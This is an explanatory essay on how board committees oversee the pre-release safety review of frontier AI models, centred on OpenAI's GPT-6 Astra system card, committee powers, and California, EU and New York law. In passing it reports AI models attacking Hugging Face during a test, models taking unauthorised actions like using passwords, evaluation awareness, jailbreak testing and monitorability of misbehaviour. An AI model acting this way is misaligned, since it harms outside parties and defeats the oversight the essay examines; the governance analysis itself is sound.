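# How a board committee reviews the safety of a frontier AI model before release

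## What is prepared before a release, and who reviews it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time of its release. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test each one before launch for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or making a biological weapon. They also test the protections around the model and study what it does when working on a task without close supervision. Some results go into a public document called a system card, while others stay in internal reports.

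At some companies, a committee of the board of directors also hears about this evidence. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described one such arrangement in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Management briefs the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, can delay a launch until the company has addressed safety concerns. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair.

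That briefing comes near the end of a long process. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good example because the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the process at length.

### From checkpoint to launch

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved along the way. Testers work on whichever checkpoint is ready, and the company may continue training afterwards. The tested version can therefore differ from the one customers receive, and someone has to argue that the test results still apply to the released version.

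Employees usually get a model before the public does. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. The third stage is external deployment. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. For Astra, it added alignment evaluations that could block internal use altogether, and it restricted use for an initial period before employees could broadly use the model as a coding agent.

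These early controls follow from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks. It sets two capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk of harm, such as trained refusals, classifiers that block certain content, limits on who gets access, and monitoring. A model at the High threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical threshold could open new routes to severe harm, and it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI applies the thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research.

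On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, having found that the model might be Critical for cybersecurity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, announced that further evaluations had confirmed the model was Critical. OpenAI launched it two days later. A board committee that waited for the formal determination before starting to read would have had a weekday or two to review the whole file.

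**Capability tests** aim to find the most a model can do. Testers call the work of drawing this out "elicitation". It includes careful prompting, tools, and software that lets the model work through a long task in many steps. A half-hearted test can make a model look safer than it is. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists full elicitation among the commitments that recur across developers' policies. In Astra's most demanding cyber tests, OpenAI's specialists gave the model source code, debugging tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, then let it work for many hours without hints. Even so, OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model might do, since better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more.

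A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions will score badly on a test made up of them, even if it knows the answers. For some tests, the developer therefore uses a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse. OpenAI did this for its tests of the Critical threshold in biology. But a helpful-only model can differ from the original in other ways, and it does not always score higher. On one protein-prediction test it did slightly worse than Astra, and OpenAI reported the better of the two results. OpenAI's other method is to count each refusal as a correct answer, which gives a cautious upper bound. On a sixty-question test of laboratory know-how, this adjustment raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past a mark of 80%.

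That 80% is an indicative threshold, a score on a single test that OpenAI takes as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. One such score isn't proof, so OpenAI's specialists consider several together, along with expert trials and outside work, before they conclude that a model is High or Critical. They acknowledge that it was difficult to set an indicative threshold at all for some of the newer biology tests.

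In **safeguard tests**, testers try to get past the model's protections. Their main tool is the jailbreak, an input designed to make a model give help that it was trained to refuse. The Astra card has one chapter on jailbreaks against the model alone, without the classifiers and other systems that surround it in commercial use, and another on attacks against the model and those systems together. A poor result for the model alone may be tolerable if the surrounding systems stop the attacks, but a good result for the model alone does not show that those systems work.

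**Alignment tests.** A model can also cause harm without a malicious user. A misaligned action is one a model takes on its own initiative against its instructions or outside its authority, such as using a password that nobody gave it permission to use. OpenAI put Astra into staged situations where such a shortcut was available. It also replayed 54,218 past tasks that its employees had done with Codex, its coding tool. The company kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce that turn, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor then graded what each had done. A weakness of all such tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

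**Outside testing.** Several organisations tested Astra before launch, but not all of them tested the same version. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, had access to a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had access to a near-final version for three days. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, attacked a checkpoint that had its safeguards switched on. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model's behaviour and how easily it could be monitored, Irregular tested its hacking ability, and four private firms looked for jailbreaks. The card calls several versions "Astra", so a number from it means little unless the reader knows which version produced it.

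### Who writes, who advises, who decides

Company staff produce most of the evidence and write it up. At OpenAI, it has recently become less clear which staff do this. Goryachev (2026), a blogger, relayed in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* a Financial Times report of 17 August that the company had split its Preparedness team among other groups. The team had tested whether OpenAI's models could help with biological and cyber attacks. This account is secondhand, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, the change happened about two weeks before the Astra launch, and a committee would want to know which managers now answer for the test results.

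A separate internal document, the safeguards report, covers the protections. It goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which the Preparedness Framework describes as a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders. The group reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient. According to OpenAI's announcement of the revised framework, it can then recommend approving deployment, doing further evaluation, or strengthening the protections. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision.

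The advisory group advises, management decides, and the committee oversees. These roles are easy to confuse because all three bodies may look at the same slides in the same week. The advisory group's members hold senior posts in the company whose product they are assessing, and their advice is not binding. The committee is the first body in this process that sits outside management, although it relies on management's briefing for its information, at least initially. OpenAI's 2024 announcement did add regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams, and regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release.

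It is less certain how much of the chain applies to decisions short of a launch. Under the 2024 text, leadership will brief the committee on major releases. Under the November 2026 post, which also covers earlier stages, determinations only "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A decision to let thousands of employees use a new model could therefore go to the advisory group and the committee, or to neither. This gap matters for a model at the Critical threshold, because the framework treats the risk as starting before launch.

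The rules are also changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The breach happened during a test in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Other developers divide the work differently. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer have made the corresponding decision and shared it with the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigns the review to internal governance councils.

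The last step is publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on launch day, so the public, and any outside expert who might have spotted an error, first read it when the model was already being released.

### Cards, reports and safety cases

The documents have similar names but serve different purposes. The oldest is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They proposed a short document to accompany a trained model, listing the model's intended uses and its measured performance across different groups of people and conditions. Their examples were a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments, neither of which raised concerns about hacking.

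Like a model card, a system card is a public record, but it covers the filters, monitors and access rules around the model as well as the model itself. It reports tests for both severe harm and ordinary performance. Some developers still use the name "model card" for a document that serves much the same purpose.

A safeguards report is narrower and more detailed. It covers the protections and whether they are good enough, and its first readers are the people who advise on the release and decide whether it goes ahead. When OpenAI revised its framework, the technology news site The Decoder reported that the company planned to publish a safeguards report with each launch, alongside its existing capabilities report on what the model can do. For Astra, the public got a summary of the safeguards report inside the system card. That may well be the right decision, since a full report would help attackers,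 but it is less than OpenAI reportedly planned.

In its risk report, Anthropic periodically assesses the overall risk from its models and the measures against that risk, whereas a system card covers a particular release.

Unlike all of these, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A system card can list forty test results and leave the reader to decide what they show together. The writer of a safety case has to start with the claim, say what would need to be true for it to hold, and give evidence for each part, which makes gaps in the argument visible. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used this approach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement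 learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors would be hard. By November it was listing safety cases among the new processes it had introduced. A director who receives a document called a safety case should probably check whether it fits the September description or the November one.

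OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* can also cause confusion. It describes the company's procedures for the purposes of Californian and European law. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework and contains no verdict on any particular model.

### What a system card contains

The Astra card has ten chapters in its main text.

| Chapter | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety overview | Seven main points about the launch |
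| 2. Model data and training | Training data and methods, in general terms |
| 3. Internal deployment | Controls on the model inside OpenAI |
| 4. Model safety | Responses to harmful requests, protection of users under 18, image inputs |
| 5. Robustness | Jailbreaks, and malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads |
| 6. Health | Medical questions and simulated mental-health conversations |
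| 7. Hallucinations | Factual errors in conversations that users had flagged |
| 8. Alignment | Respect for restrictions, deception of users, replayed internal tasks, outside tests |
| 9. Monitorability | Whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions |
| 10. Preparedness | Dangerous capabilities in three areas, threat scenarios, safeguards |

The case for releasing a Critical model depends mostly on chapters 3, 8, 9 and 10, though the chapters on health and factual errors matter to a great many users. The chapters are not arranged by their importance to a board, and chapter 10 is the longest and most technical of those four.

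The card's main text runs to about 190,000 characters, or roughly 30,000 words, with 56 numbered figures and 22 numbered tables. It would take two hours to read at an ordinary pace, and it is harder to read than ordinary prose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued the same day, has about 850 words and is nearly identical to the card's first chapter. Both report that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, but only the card now has a further sentence referring readers to the limits of that finding, including those that evaluation awareness introduces.

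The card has also changed since the launch. On 9 September OpenAI expanded its account of the alignment tests' limitations to make clear that observing no failures in them does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. On 22 September it corrected several health scores because it had set up the earlier evaluations wrongly, and added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Keeping a dated change log is better practice than editing silently. But because the current card differs from the one available at release, minutes that record only that directors "reviewed the system card" do not show which version they had.

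The larger difficulty is that the card deliberately omits some details. OpenAI describes its safeguards chapter as "a public summary of our internal Safeguards Report", and explains that the full report has details unsuitable for publication, such as information that would help attackers. The internal report informed the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. A director who has read only the card has therefore read less than the people whose judgement the committee is supposed to oversee. The passage does not mention the committee, so readers cannot tell from it whether the directors had the full report, a briefing on it, or neither.

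The card leaves out information that a reader would need to assess the biology safeguards. OpenAI built three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and a different kind of attacker, and used them to work out which steps towards a weapon to test its protections against. It shared the scenarios with a few trusted outsiders but did not include them in the card. Readers of the card can learn how often Astra refused the requests in the test set, but they cannot check whether those requests resemble what the attackers in the scenarios would ask for. The committee can check this if one of its members asks to see the scenarios.

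## What power a board committee has over a release

Companies tend to describe a board committee's role as "oversight", which can cover four different powers. A committee with a right to be informed receives the evidence and hears what management has decided. A committee with a right to be consulted gives its opinion before the decision, but management can overrule it. A committee with a power to halt can stop a release, but the release goes ahead unless the committee acts. A right of approval is the strongest of the four, because the release cannot happen until the committee says yes.

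| Power | If the committee does nothing | If the committee objects |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | The release goes ahead | The release can still go ahead |
| To be consulted | The release goes ahead once management has asked | Management has to listen, and can overrule |
| To halt | The release goes ahead | The release stops |
| To approve | The release waits | The release stops |

The difference between a power to halt a release and a right to approve it matters when directors run short of time. Suppose a committee gets the file on a Tuesday for a Thursday launch and can't decide by then. If the release needs its approval, management has to wait while the committee keeps reading, but if the committee can only halt a release, the launch goes ahead.

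### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

When OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, the committee's initial role was to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor chaired it, alongside directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman and chief executive Sam Altman. Five senior employees also joined, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security, so people who built and tested the models sat on the committee that would review their work.

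In September 2024 OpenAI's board changed the committee's membership and powers. Altman left and Kolter became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, who co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command. The committee had previously made recommendations, but now it would supervise safety evaluations and could delay a launch (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI also planned a single company-wide safety framework, with criteria for a successful launch, and gave the committee the right to approve it. But it did not say in the announcement whether the committee's four directors could stop a launch that the rest of the board wanted.

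The attorneys general of California and Delaware settled much of this a year later. OpenAI, which had started as a nonprofit, wanted in 2025 to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would control that company and hold about 26% of its value, according to KPBS (2025). Both attorneys general have a legal role in protecting charities, and they agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

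Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the new company. A contract between the two must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require protective measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, so it can do more than check whether management followed its own rules. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

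Other conditions concern the directors' incentives. On safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI at or above human level) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, though he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year the nonprofit's board must also have at least two directors, including the chair, who do not sit on the company's board.

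On paper, the committee holds both of the strongest powers, but it is harder to tell how they work. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal advocates who monitor the restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract behind the approval right, and called on it to release the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly what counts as an action "relating to safety and security". The launch of Astra surely would, but it is unclear whether resuming a training run after an incident would.

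OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, six months before these agreements, and does not yet reflect them. It gives the committee only "oversight" of the leadership's decisions. Someone who had read only that sentence would probably guess that the committee had a right to be informed, or at most consulted.

The framework also has little detail at the Critical level. If a model reaches Critical capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical without first adding any such standard to the framework. While OpenAI was rewriting the framework, the committee could halt Astra but had no published standard for judging it.

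Accounts of the Astra decision differ too. The system card's passage on the safeguards report doesn't mention the committee. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes the committee as having the final say over releases such as Astra. Both accounts could be right if leadership decided and the committee then approved, but the passage doesn't show whether that happened.

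### What the chair has said about using the power

In November 2025, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He also said that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed authorities the committee already had.

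Six months later, Kolter answered under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who claimed that the company and Altman had abandoned its charitable mission. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony of 12 May 2026 from the trial transcript. He said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that many other times it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said that he had met no pushback.

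Kolter's account is the best public evidence that the committee's power is real, though it leaves out which models were involved, how long the delays lasted and what changed as a result. He also used the word "requested", and if management has agreed every time, there has been no test of what happens when it refuses. His mention of a "final review" suggests that, in practice, releases wait for the committee, which would be closer to a right of approval than to a power to halt. He had made no public comment on the summer's security incidents by mid-September, when Сизов wrote.

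The membership has changed since he testified. O'Brien counted four members in November 2025. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings of their answers, announced on 9 September 2026 that he was joining, so there are now five if nobody has left. His appointment may also meet the condition about directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board, which was due by late October 2026, since his announcement mentions only that board. It would fit Delaware's wording but may not fit California's, which calls for a "current" director of the nonprofit to serve only on that board, because Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed.

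### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy, have made the decision about a particular model before sharing it with the board, so the board has in effect had a right to be informed. The board has had more say over the policy itself, because the 2024 and 2025 versions required it to approve changes, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

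The trust has a different power, which is to choose members of Anthropic's board. Over several years this could change who runs the company and how cautious it is, but it would be too slow to stop a launch that is only days away.

Google DeepMind's system of internal governance councils does not give the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, a vote on whether to release a model. The directors may well hear about important launches, and they have a general legal duty to oversee the company, but neither gives them a say in a particular release.

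It is hard to tell what power directors at Meta and xAI have over a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Until one of these companies shows otherwise, it is probably best to assume that a director there could not block a model.

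The study also looked for an executive with dedicated responsibility for risk. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned something similar. The frameworks scored for OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI did not include one. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores measure written commitments, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents.

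Governance was also where companies fell furthest short of the best commitments their peers had already made. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, while the median was 20%. Unlike measuring whether a model can help build a weapon, writing down who can stop a release does not require solving a hard scientific problem, and banks and airlines have had to do comparable things for decades.

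### The White House Accord

Google, Meta and xAI have since promised to set up a board committee. On 29 September 2026, their leaders and those of Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

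Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the committee's task is to oversee the teams that run the controls, receive reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify. The external auditor's report could be valuable to directors because it would give them an account that management did not write.

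But the accord, as Mascellino and Business Standard describe it, doesn't give a board committee the power to approve or halt a release. A company could apparently satisfy the fourth layer with a committee that reads every report and presses management to fix every fault, but can't hold back a launch while the faults are being fixed. OpenAI's committee already has considerably more power than that, though such a committee would still be an improvement for a company whose board had no formal role.

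The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. Neither account defines "independent", and the definition can matter a great deal. The California agreement, for example, requires a majority of OpenAI's company board to be independent, which rules out employees and managers, but it lets the company board judge whether a director's other interests could compromise their judgement. It is also unclear which board the accord refers to in xAI's case, since SpaceX bought the company earlier in 2026.

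The commitments are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", and the signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn them into law.

Two signatories have since taken steps on outside evaluation, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, though not to its model architectures. OpenAI disclosed a pilot in which researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Neither step gives a board committee new authority, and the pilot would help OpenAI's directors much more if they could read the unredacted findings.

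### The GPT-4 trial in India

The right to approve a release works only if nobody can release the model without that approval. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest partner, once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve models before use. A trial of GPT-4 in India reportedly went ahead without the board's approval.

The board came up again during Musk's lawsuit. His lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on safety, Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom. She testified that the model had not presented a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her testimony calls for some caution because she was a witness for the side suing OpenAI. However, she played down the model's danger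 and agreed under questioning that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own xAI. Former directors also said they had raised concerns about the company's safety processes, according to Courthouse News.

If the reports are right, the joint board had the strongest power in the table above, but the trial started anyway. In practice, the board had only a right to be informed, and perhaps not until after the trial had started.

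The 2025 agreements would not necessarily prevent a repeat. The committee oversees model development and deployment at OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates". Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, but OpenAI does not control Microsoft. If a partner that already had a copy of a model deployed it early, the committee's rights would seem to cover only OpenAI's earlier decision to hand the model over. A director would therefore want to know who can technically switch a model on, inside and outside the company, and whether the system prevents them from doing so before the committee approves.

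### Can directors judge a frontier model?

A common objection to this whole arrangement is that directors lack the independence, the expertise or the time to use their powers well.

Critics have a fair point about independence. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Most of the people who could halt a launch were therefore also directors of the business that stood to gain from it. OpenAI's answer is that the conditions allow these directors to consider only the mission on safety matters and require them to take annual training on their duties to each board. This helps a little, but a rule about what directors may consider is very hard to enforce because nobody can see what a director had in mind when voting. The rule that keeps the chair off the company's board is easier to check, and I expect it to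 do more to protect the committee's independence.

Christiano's arrival is some evidence of independence, though he is only one of perhaps five members. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 15% over the next three years, while stressing that the number was a subjective belief. New directors don't usually write this about a company they are about to oversee.

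The objection that directors lack technical expertise is weaker than it was. Kolter and Christiano can both find the flaws in a technical evaluation, and Nakasone knows cyber operations from experience. Directors need to notice when a result comes from a different checkpoint than the one being released, or when a test leaves out the dangerous case. They don't need to rerun the tests, just as an audit committee doesn't need to count the stock itself. Still, a committee that relies on one or two specialists to notice these problems is likely to miss them when those specialists are ill or wrong.

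Time is the hardest of the three. The members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who co-wrote the report, had told O'Brien ten months earlier, in 2025, that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

The California agreement, however, requires the company to provide the nonprofit, free of charge, with the staff and services it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee has no staff of its own, the nonprofit's board could insist that the company provide them. But nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, which raises the problem of independence again.

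Even a well-staffed committee cannot act on something it has not heard about. There were warning signs inside OpenAI for weeks before its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 27 June, the company's responders linked suspicious activity by the models to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it was not required. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Kolter has a right to the information that OpenAI's directors receive, but that right does not cover incidents that management hasn't reported to them.

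Employees are the committee's obvious second source of information. But in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote to the committee that the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. They dispute this. Whoever is right, the committee's directors are part-time and have no known staff of their own, so they need employees to feel safe talking to them.

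## What the law requires of developers and their directors

California, the European Union and New York have each passed a law that requires a developer releasing a frontier model to produce certain documents, and penalises the developer if they are false. None of these laws requires a board to approve the release. OpenAI's committee got its power over releases from the company itself and from the company's agreements with two attorneys general.

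Directors have a separate duty to make an honest effort to find out whether their company is obeying the law. Delaware judges have developed this duty since 1996, and shareholders can sue directors who breach it. Most of these suits fail, but three that survived, involving ice cream, a cancer drug and airliners, give some idea of what a court might expect a board to do with a system card.

### California's SB 53

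California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

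The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. But the developer decides what to write on each subject. SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk, and a framework that left every release decision to the chief executive would apparently satisfy it.

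The law now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which was previously voluntary. A director at OpenAI would want to know whether this requirement covers a commitment that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, and not in the Frontier Governance Framework that the company wrote with this law in mind. A developer also has up to 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, with its reasons, so a board could review a model under rules that the public hasn't seen yet.

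The developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published, but it must justify the redactions and keep the removed information for five years.

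SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to outsiders, so a developer does not have to issue a transparency report when its employees start using a model. Instead, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to an analysis by the Legislature.

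Directors appear only in the whistleblower provisions of SB 53. A large developer must let employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report dangers anonymously, and share their reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. These reports give directors information that doesn't depend on management's briefing, but on a quarterly schedule a warning could reach them weeks after the launch it concerned.

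SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about a large developer's compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The legislature had cut this maximum from $10 million. $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The ban would probably not cover the health scores that OpenAI corrected in the Astra card, because those scores are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

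An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends that approach, arguing that AI is changing too quickly for anyone to write good detailed rules yet. It describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. That checking will need staff and money, and the state's Department of Justice asked for $4.3 million to carry out its new duties, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*.

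### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

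The Act has little detail on how to do this, so the European Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the relevant one here, and Meta declined to sign.

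Under that chapter, the developer writes a model report and gives it to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable, including the safety margins it allowed, and identify the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how the developer decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The developer includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs with the test results so that officials can form their own view.

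This is much closer to a safety case than anything SB 53 requires, because the developer has to set out an argument as well as its results. A committee would benefit from asking for the page on when the justification fails, because it effectively lists reasons to reopen the decision. The public may see only a summary of the report. The AI Office may have to wait for the full version, because a developer acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the rest up to 15 business days later.

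The code also covers the board, which it calls the "management body in its supervisory function", a term that includes the separate supervisory boards of some European companies. A signatory can meet the code's requirement for oversight of systemic risk by assigning it to a committee of that body or to another suitable independent body. Executives who run research or products are responsible for managing the risks, a different executive supports and monitors their work, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks that the risk management system works.

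None of this gives the committee a vote on a release. It's also debatable whether an internal council of executives, like Google DeepMind's, would count as an independent body.

A developer that intentionally or negligently gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a month before Astra's launch, so there is little record yet of how the Commission will use them.

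### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It now follows California's law closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final version adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, gives the threshold for a frontier model as 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's. A developer that has prepared its documents for California should already have much of what New York requires.

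The main addition in New York's RAISE Act is a regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a new office with rulemaking power in the state's Department of Financial Services. California's agencies have much less room to write rules under SB 53. New York's law does not require a board to approve releases, but the department already requires the boards of banks and insurers to oversee cybersecurity risk. The department could try something similar with AI developers, though there is no sign yet of whether it will.

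Under New York's RAISE Act, a prohibited false statement can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, according to IRMI. The original version of the act set these limits at $10 million and $30 million. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, a less authoritative source, also lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file required disclosures. New York can't enforce these penalties until January.

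### The first lawsuits

California's largest enforcement action so far relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026 the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Seven weeks earlier, he had subpoenaed the company about security incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law.

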